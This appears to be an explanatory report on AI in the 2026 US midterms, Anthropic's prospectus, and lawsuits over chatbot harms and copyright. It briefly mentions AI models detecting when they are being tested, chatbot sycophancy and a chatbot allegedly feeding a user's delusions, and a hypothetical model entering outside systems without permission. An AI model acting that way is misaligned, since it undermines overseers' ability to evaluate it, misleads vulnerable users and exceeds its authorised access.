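In the elections of 3 November 2026, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They also took six governorships from the Republicans, as Lau and colleagues report, and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The attorney general offices may matter most for developers in the near term, because a state attorney general can sue without waiting for Congress, as California's has done.

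The most quoted evidence that AI influenced the election result is the NBC exit poll. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23 percent of voters called the subject "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called it a "major" factor, which add up to the 56 percent in the headlines. Reports differ on what the subject was. Nazzaro and Frazin write that the question was about data centres, while Crowell & Moring write that it was about AI and data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) uses "AI data centers" for a similar finding, which makes the answer about the buildings rather than AI in general.

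Exit polls have known limits even when the wording is clear. Edwards-Levy (2025) explains in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump* that CNN combines thousands of interviews before election day with others at polling places, and later adjusts the results to match the actual vote. She recommends treating the findings as estimates. They are good for describing who voted and what they believed.

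Polls are poor at showing why people voted as they did. A Democrat and a Republican who both dislike data centres can call them crucial, vote for their usual parties, and both count towards the 56 percent. Voters can also call several subjects crucial at once, so the figure doesn't show whether AI matters more to them than the price of petrol. In a Marquette poll of top concerns in Wisconsin, data centres came below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

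*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65 percent opposed a data centre in their community. Among opponents, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 percent for the Republican. Much of that gap reflects party, since Democrats were more likely than Republicans to oppose data centres. But opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics.

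That is the best available evidence that the issue helped Democrats, but it is only an association. People who already meant to vote against the president's party may have taken up a complaint that Democratic candidates were making. CBS found that most Republicans opposed a local data centre and mostly voted Republican anyway. An analyst at the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, but the polls don't support a claim that strong.

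### Data-centre votes and power pledges

Voters approved 40 of 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres, across ten states, according to a count by the election site Ballotpedia and CNBC. The one that failed, in Harwood, North Dakota, would have added extra review of industrial projects. Ohio held 21 of the votes. The Free Press Journal notes that counts differ between trackers, and that the measures ranged from outright bans to non-binding votes.

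The August survey asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. Environmental damage was the most common, cited by 28 percent of respondents, followed by the quality of local life at 15 percent. Ten percent mentioned electricity and water bills, and only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Most of these people, then, objected to the building itself, as they might to a large warehouse that used as much power. But CBS found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good are more likely to oppose a data centre nearby.

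Politicians who changed their position late gained little from it. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, announced in 2026 that Texas would stop issuing permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, and Texas then shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned on the permits issued after his announcement.

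Companies had begun responding to complaints about electricity bills months earlier. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres. In February Anthropic promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need and to offset the price increases they cause. In March the White House gathered Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI to sign the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. All these commitments are voluntary, like the Accord, and the pledge carries no penalty for companies that break it.

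A data centre can raise its neighbours' bills in two ways, and a promise to deal with one may not address the other. The first is the cost of new lines and substations, which a utility normally spreads over all its customers. Suppose the example developer's 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, and connecting them costs $300 million. Spread over a million households, that is $300 each. If the developer pays instead, the cost is less than three days of its turnover. A promise to pay is fairly easy to check, because the utility knows what it built and who paid.

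The second way is through the price of power itself, which tends to rise when a large new customer competes for the same supply. If it rises by 1 percent, a household paying $150 a month pays an extra $18 a year. Compensating people for that requires estimating what the price would have been without the data centre, and the company and its critics will estimate it differently.

Congress may turn the pledges into legal requirements. Crowell & Moring describe a House bill by Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, that would make data centres pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that directs the federal energy regulator to protect other customers from these costs. The majority was unusually large for a vote connected with AI, which suggests that senators in both parties had noticed the local votes.

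### Two networks of AI money

The AI industry had prepared for the election by raising money, mainly through Leading the Future, a super PAC that launched in August 2025. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates, and it has to name its donors. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), Leading the Future has one affiliate that supports Democrats, Think Big, and another that supports Republicans, American Mission. It also has a non-profit arm, Build American AI, which can run advertisements on issues without disclosing who paid.

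The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $12.5 million each in 2025, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million between them. The network wants a single national framework for AI instead of state laws, but its advertisements seldom mention that. The Los Angeles Times reported that the group planned to talk about the economy and immigration, a method it copied from the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which used it in 2024.

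Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Anthropic pledged $20 million to the group in February 2026, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) later found that half of the $80 million raised by Public First's committee, Public First Action, had come from Anthropic. The spending and results in the table are election-week figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when some races were still undecided.

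| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic |
| Raised | $125 million, by its own account | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own account |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't mean that its money worked better, because many of its candidates held safe seats and would have won without it. It did badly in harder races. It spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina in one of the year's biggest upsets. Public First also had mixed results. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, several of its Republicans lost, but it gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott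 Wiener, who won.

The industry's money also went mostly to primaries, where parties choose their candidates. Fewer people vote in them and many don't know the candidates, so advertising can have more effect. According to an analysis by The Intercept, reported by HR NEWS, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general elections. The Intercept attributes the drop to the public's mood, though a strategy built around primaries would have produced part of it anyway.

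Donors can't be sure that the candidates they back will support their position. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its largest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. But blocking laws, the network's main aim, takes less support than passing them. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, so a modest number of friendly senators can be enough to stop it.

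Anthropic's political money may also serve its own interests, since stricter rules would cost less for a company that already publishes a safety framework and pays for outside tests than for a competitor that doesn't. But Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair process, and its own models would be among the first affected. Voters had no easy way to weigh these motives. Both networks drew on fortunes from AI, and many of their advertisements were about other subjects.

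### Alex Bores's primary

Leading the Future set out to defeat one candidate, Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. He ran for Congress in the 12th district, in Manhattan, which is safely Democratic, so the primary on 23 June decided who would hold the seat. He proposed compulsory safety tests for frontier models and, in April, a tax on AI to compensate workers who lose their jobs.

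Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* puts AI-linked spending on the race at more than $27 million. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Bores. Its advertisements attacked him for working at the data company Palantir, although Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* lists a Palantir co-founder and its chief executive among Leading the Future's backers. Committees that favour AI safety spent more than twice as much supporting Bores. His main opponent, Micah Lasher, had at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, and endorsements from the retiring congressman and Governor Hochul, for whom he had worked.

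Lasher won with 39.1 percent of the vote to Bores's 34 percent, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. The rest went to other candidates, including John F. Kennedy's grandson, who received 10.8 percent.

The result alone can't show whether the industry's $8 million in attacks defeated Bores. The attacks would have had to move at least 2.5 percent of voters from Bores to Lasher, while about $19 million of other AI money was spent on the other side. That is possible, but Lasher was the favourite from the start and had the local party behind him. Some observers think the attacks helped Bores by making a little-known assemblyman famous.

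Leading the Future also wanted to frighten other politicians. In 2024 Fairshake had spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost, and members of Congress noticed. The Bores race didn't have that effect. In his victory speech Lasher told both AI companies involved that he would not be taking his "cues from either of you". After OpenAI's employees objected, Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he would not donate again. In November Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after campaigning against data centres.

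### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, eight days before the election, Anthropic published its prospectus, the disclosures a company must make to investors when it sells shares to the public. It listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. According to Adevărul, the company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the most any listing has raised, and the shares closed the first day at $97.17. The newspaper valued the company at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and $1.27 trillion at the higher closing price. Both values can be right only if they count different numbers of shares.

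American law makes a company more careful in a prospectus than in anything else it publishes. Buyers can sue the company even for honest mistakes. They can also sue the directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares, who are liable unless they show that they took reasonable care. In 1995 Congress gave companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts, but not for forecasts made in initial public offerings. A company's best defence is to warn investors specifically about whatever might go wrong.

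Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages in its filing to warn investors about risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing the same year, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic says in the filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that a serious incident at any developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its business. Before the filing, The State of AI, a commentary site, had predicted that Anthropic's lawyers would describe catastrophe in ordinary business terms such as liability and damage to reputation, which they did only partly.

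Anthropic promises little on safety. It writes, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", which is to develop AI for humanity's benefit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and does not guarantee that it will spot every ability it ought to restrict. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic also admits models may detect when staff are testing them, which it calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The draft that newspaper describes included no figure for safety spending.

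This is consistent with Anthropic's safety policy, though it might disappoint someone who had read only that policy. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company calls the policy voluntary, and the changelog lists five versions between February and July 2026. Liability makes a company state accurately how little it is promising, but gives it no reason to promise more.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will place outside evaluators inside its offices but will slow development only if the whole industry does. He also reports the company's claim that it will fall behind its rivals unless its models help to build their successors. An investor who later saw Anthropic slow down alone would have reason to ask what had changed. The prospectus therefore somewhat reinforces the position Anthropic took in February, when it gave up its promise to pause.

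Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic expects its public positions on AI safety might lead to investigations, selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its staff. The Pentagon had already treated the company unfavourably in purchasing. Anthropic also warns in the filing that organised opposition to data centres could make it harder to get enough computing power, so November's local votes could affect the value of its shares.

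Shareholders can't do much about any of this. The seven founders jointly control a single share that always carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust elects most of the board. This partly answers the fear that public investors would push the company to drop its safety work, but it also means those investors can't vote to make the founders keep a safety promise. They can sell their shares, or sue if the prospectus was false.

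### The example developer's prospectus

Suppose the example developer sells 100 million shares at $100 each on 15 February 2027. Its prospectus warns that its models "could" enter outside systems without permission. On 1 March the company links its model to a January break-in, and its share price falls to $90 when it announces this.

Buyers could argue that the warning was misleading because it described as a possibility something that had already happened. American courts have accepted that argument in other industries. The company might reply that it didn't yet know, but that is usually no defence. Buyers could claim up to the $10 fall on each share, or $1 billion in total, less any part the company could show had another cause. The $1 billion is about nine days' turnover and more than 300 times the $3 million that a first violation could cost in all three states with frontier laws combined.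 The organisation whose system the model entered would get none of the money, which would all go to people who had bought the shares.

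## Lawsuits by users' families and by authors

Congress wrote a law specifically to protect investors from false prospectuses. Parents whose teenager died after long conversations with a chatbot, and novelists whose books a developer copied, mostly depend on more general laws on defective products, negligence, deception and copyright.

A private lawsuit can change what a company does without a new statute. The plaintiff claims that an existing rule covers a new situation. The company usually asks the judge to dismiss the case, and the judge decides whether the claim could succeed if everything the plaintiff alleges were true. If it could, the case moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The case then leads to a ruling, a trial or, most often, a settlement. The company may change its product at any point to limit damages or avoid another suit.

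Discovery gives outsiders access that no voluntary arrangement has matched. In the copyright suits against OpenAI in New York, news organisations first asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, then tried to hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). When METR examined the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose which weeks METR could study, whereas in a lawsuit the judge decides what the company must hand over. The plaintiffs' lawyers must usually keep the material confidential, however, and the public learns only what reaches open court.

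### Two cases about teenagers

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot on the company's app, Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters. She alleged that the app lacked proper safeguards and responded badly when he expressed distress. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had since rehired them.

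On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. According to Futurism, she dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress but allowed the product liability claims against all of them. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The agreement came before a jury heard the evidence or a higher court reviewed Conway's ruling.

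Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) lists seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, over ChatGPT's design and the lack of warnings, and two are for negligence on the same grounds. The others are unfair competition, wrongful death, and a survival action, which continues the claims Adam could have brought himself.

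OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company blamed improper use and pointed to its terms of service, which forbid users to seek advice about self-harm. OpenAI also said that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that people he turned to had ignored him. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that Adam had used ChatGPT as OpenAI programmed it to work. Adam's conversations with ChatGPT are sealed.

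California's courts have since put the Raine case and similar suits before one judge, Ethan Schulman, who can settle their common questions together. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), three of the five people who died in the first eight cases were adults, aged 23 to 48. Protections for minors would not have covered them. By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the judge had not yet decided whether ChatGPT is legally a product.

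### Is a chatbot a product?

That question matters because strict liability applies to products and not to services. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, but someone harmed by a service usually has to prove carelessness.

Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to her order as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open after her ruling. That understates what she wrote, but she ruled early in the case, on allegations that nobody had yet proved.

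OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". If Schulman agrees, the point will be "dispositive", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). That ruling would end the strict liability claims, but the Raines' two negligence claims don't depend on ChatGPT being a product.

Even if the chatbot is a product, the families have to show that it was defective. In California, one way is to show that the risks of a design outweigh its benefits, and a safer design that the company could have used is strong evidence of this. The Raines argue that OpenAI already had one. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the company used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to apply it to conversations about self-harm. OpenAI could reply that cutting off someone in distress may also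 do harm, and a jury would need expert evidence to judge that.

### Did the company owe a duty, and did the output cause the harm?

Negligence requires a duty of care, and courts have long hesitated to make one person responsible for another's suicide. In 1988 the California Supreme Court held that a church whose pastors had counselled a young man had no legal duty to prevent his suicide. The families' best answer is that OpenAI, unlike the church, sold a system it had designed to keep people talking, and that the system itself made matters worse. A company normally has to take reasonable care that its own conduct doesn't create a foreseeable danger.

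It is less clear how far the duty extends. One of the coordinated cases concerns the mother of a ChatGPT user. He killed her and then himself, allegedly after the chatbot had fed his delusions about her. His estate sued separately in federal court, and in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss that suit as a duplicate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). The judge did not decide whether OpenAI owed a duty to the mother or the son.

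Causation will probably be the hardest thing for the families to prove. They must show that the chatbot was a substantial cause, though not the only one, and suicide rarely has a single cause. OpenAI disputes causation by pointing to Adam Raine's earlier difficulties. This argument may reduce the damages without defeating the claim, because a person who was already vulnerable can still be harmed, and many vulnerable people will use a chatbot marketed to the general public.

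The argument about misuse is weaker. A manufacturer remains responsible for misuse it should have foreseen, and a rule against discussing self-harm suggests that OpenAI foresaw this. Companies also find it hard to rely on rules they don't enforce. Oregon's attorney general alleges that until August 2026 a child over 13 could open a ChatGPT account without confirming a parent's permission.

People who suffered delusions or dependence but no physical injury may find it harder to win their lawsuits. Mondaq's article cites a New York federal court's December 2025 decision to dismiss claims over gambling addiction because the state's product liability law required a physical injury.

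### Does free speech or Section 230 protect the company?

American courts have regularly thrown out suits that blamed a song, film or game for a death, because the First Amendment protects what those works express. Character Technologies relied on these decisions in its motion to dismiss, as AEI, a Washington think tank, explains. The company also argued that its users have a right to receive what the chatbots write.

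Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold, at that early stage, that a language model's output is speech, because the defendants had not explained why it should be. Her ruling left the question open, though people sometimes claim it established that chatbots have no constitutional protection.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, criticizes Conway's analysis as cursory. The criticism has some merit, because people choose a model's training data and reward it for some kinds of answers, much as an editor shapes a magazine, and readers have an interest in the result whoever wrote it. Still, constitutional protection for a chatbot's words wouldn't necessarily protect a company that failed to check ages or warn parents. Conway's distinction between an app's design and the ideas in it works well for those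 failures, but badly for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because that design choice appears only in the chatbot's words.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is a separate defence. Since 1996 it has protected online services from liability as publishers of information that others provide, so a forum's owner is usually not liable for a user's post. A chatbot composes its own answers, so a developer would have to argue that the information came from the user or the training data. According to the National Law Review article, this is highly unlikely to succeed. Social media companies have a stronger claim to Section 230 protection, yet judges have allowed suits over the design of their platforms to go ahead.

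*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that early victories like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope or lead to enough lawsuits to overwhelm the AI industry. So far, the families have shown only that their claims deserve a hearing, but that was enough to produce five settlements.

### Regulators, legislators and changes for minors

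On 25 August 2025, the day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general wrote to about a dozen AI companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Google, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for knowingly harming children. The letter followed a Reuters report that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors.

On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, and how they limit the chatbots' effects on children. The commission was gathering information for a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Five days later, in testimony to a Senate committee, Garcia (2025) objected to chatbot memory that builds a "psychiatric profile" of children.

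California addressed some of these concerns in SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed on 13 October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. From July 2027 they must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

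Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. SB 53 gives victims of a catastrophe no such right. A family suing under SB 243 doesn't have to prove that the chatbot is a product, but it still has to link the injury to the violation. The extra duties toward minors apply only if the operator knows the user's age, so companies have little reason to find out.

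The companies changed their products during the same months. In autumn 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 could no longer have back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots, which had been the app's main purpose. Thubron reports that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18 as a result of the Raine suit, and eased its restrictions on mental health topics about a month later. OpenAI also introduced parental controls. In May 2026 it added a feature, available only to adults, that lets ChatGPT contact another person if a user reports suicidal intentions. Parts of the feature require consent in advance.

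The suits were not the only pressure on the companies, so it is unclear exactly how much of the change they caused. But chatbots for teenagers had been on the market for years without these limits, and the companies introduced them within about three months of the Raine complaint.

People disagree about whether the limits work. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) describes tests by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, which sent ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 18, more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. The chatbot offered no hotline, professional or medical resource in reply to a quarter of them. Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules, but OpenAI or anyone else could repeat the tests to check the results.

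States then began suing OpenAI. Florida's Attorney General sued in June 2026, eight more states sued on 14 October, and Oregon sued on 17 November for at least $2 billion. The main allegation in the October suits is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Iowa adds a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

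A state that sues for deception avoids much of what makes the families' cases hard, because it doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. Oregon also claims negligence and public nuisance, so it will face the same arguments about duty and cause as the families. It based its $2 billion figure on the number of children in the state who use or can use ChatGPT, which is a better measure of exposure than of harm.

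### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in 2024 for using their books to train Claude without permission. Anthropic relied on fair use, a rule that excuses some unauthorised copying. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on each kind of copying. According to Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026), he found that training the model was fair use because it was "quintessentially transformative", meaning that it served a new purpose, and because the model did not produce substitutes for the books. He also found that buying printed books and scanning them was fair use. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a central library,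 whether or not it would use them for training. Alsup did not excuse this and ordered a trial on damages.

Under American copyright law, a court can award up to $150,000 for each work a company wilfully infringes, and normally at least $750. Anthropic settled before trial for $1.5 billion. The settlement covers a little over 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). That comes to about $3,100 per book, about four times the usual minimum and 2 percent of the maximum. The number is far below seven million partly because the library held duplicates and partly because the class included only books registered in time with the US Copyright Office.

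Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. She rejected objections that the sum was too small and awarded the lawyers about $101 million of the $187.5 million they had requested (The Straits Times' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.9 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026); the headline's figure is in Singapore dollars). After those fees, roughly $2,900 per book remains before other costs. An author who shares it equally with a publisher would get about $1,450.

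In return, the class gave up its claims over Anthropic's conduct up to 25 August 2025. It kept its claims over what Claude writes, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Writers who opted out can sue on their own, which is expensive. Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reports that the journalist John Carreyrou and others sued Anthropic, Google, xAI and three more companies together, and a judge made them bring a separate case against each.

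After the approval, Anthropic's deputy general counsel said that Alsup's finding on training "remains the law today". This overstates the finding's legal force, because a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges and the settlement meant that no appeals court would review this one.

### The first appeals ruling on AI training

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, because the thirteen authors had offered no meaningful evidence that Meta's models would flood the market for their books. He added that such copying will often be illegal and that companies will generally have to pay for it.

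The first federal appeals court to consider AI training ruled against the AI company in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, decided the case on 29 September 2026. ROSS, a start-up, had trained a search tool for lawyers on about 25,000 memos based on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters' research service, Westlaw.

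National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* goes through the four fair use factors. The use was commercial and "minimally transformative, at best", because ROSS's tool did what Westlaw already does and was meant to replace it. The nature of the work favoured ROSS, since headnotes are mostly factual. But ROSS took more than it needed, because the court opinions were free to copy. The copying also harmed Westlaw's market and a new market for licensing headnotes as training data.

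ROSS's tool only retrieved passages from existing opinions, and the court distinguished it from models that generate new text. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* therefore concludes that the ruling doesn't decide whether training a chatbot on books is fair use.

The Third Circuit's reasoning on licensing could still affect developers. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) finds that reasoning hard to reconcile with the California rulings. Chhabria thought it was circular to count lost licence fees as harm, since any unpaid use deprives the owner of a fee it might have charged. The Third Circuit counted those fees without discussing that objection. If other courts follow it, each licence a developer buys from a publisher could become evidence that it should have paid other publishers too.

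| | Bartz v. Anthropic | Kadrey v. Meta | Thomson Reuters v. ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Trial court, California | Trial court, California | Appeals court, Third Circuit |
| Material copied | Books | Books | Legal summaries |
| Does the AI write new text? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Was the training fair use? | Yes | Yes, on these authors' evidence | No |
| Do lost licence fees for training count as harm? | No | No | Yes |

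OpenAI asked the New York court on 4 September 2026 to rule that its training was fair use. That case has a fuller record than the others. The record includes the 20 million conversations, which may show whether ChatGPT's answers replace the works it trained on.

### What a settlement leaves undecided

Authors had complained for years about developers using pirated books, but no company policy had got them paid. The Bartz suit won them payment within two years and made public a library whose size Anthropic had not announced. The EU's training-data summaries give rights holders information but no money. Even without a binding precedent, the suit shows other developers fairly clearly that buying books is much cheaper than defending the use of pirated copies in court.

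The chatbot settlements offer less guidance because their terms are not public. Other companies can't tell what Character.AI paid or whether it promised to keep minors out of its open-ended chats. The company declared bankruptcy in October 2026, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. A family that sues a bankrupt company has to wait for payment along with its other creditors. Whoever buys the app may also be free to drop the age limit, unless a law or the undisclosed settlement terms prevent it.

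A defendant can choose which cases produce precedent by settling the ones it expects to lose and fighting the rest. Garcia and the authors had good reasons to settle, since a trial is slow and painful and they might have lost. But each settlement leaves the public without a ruling. This strategy is harder for OpenAI with 33 suits before one judge, because it would have to settle many of them to avoid a decision on whether ChatGPT is a product.

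Like the liability that Senator Hawley wants for damage by AI agents, these suits also begin only after someone has been hurt.

### The example developer as a defendant

If the example developer had trained its model on the same 482,000 pirated books, settling at Anthropic's price would cost it $1.5 billion, or about 14 days of turnover. The maximum award at trial would be $72 billion, or nearly 22 months of turnover, so a company might settle even if it thought it would probably do much better in court.

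The organisation whose system the model entered could sue too, but only if it found out whose model had broken in. If it spent $2 million on investigating and repairing the damage and recovered the full amount, the developer would pay less than half an hour's turnover. The organisation might not win, because courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, and the developer could argue that nothing physical was damaged. Any money it won would at least go to the organisation itself, unlike a state penalty or an investors' settlement.
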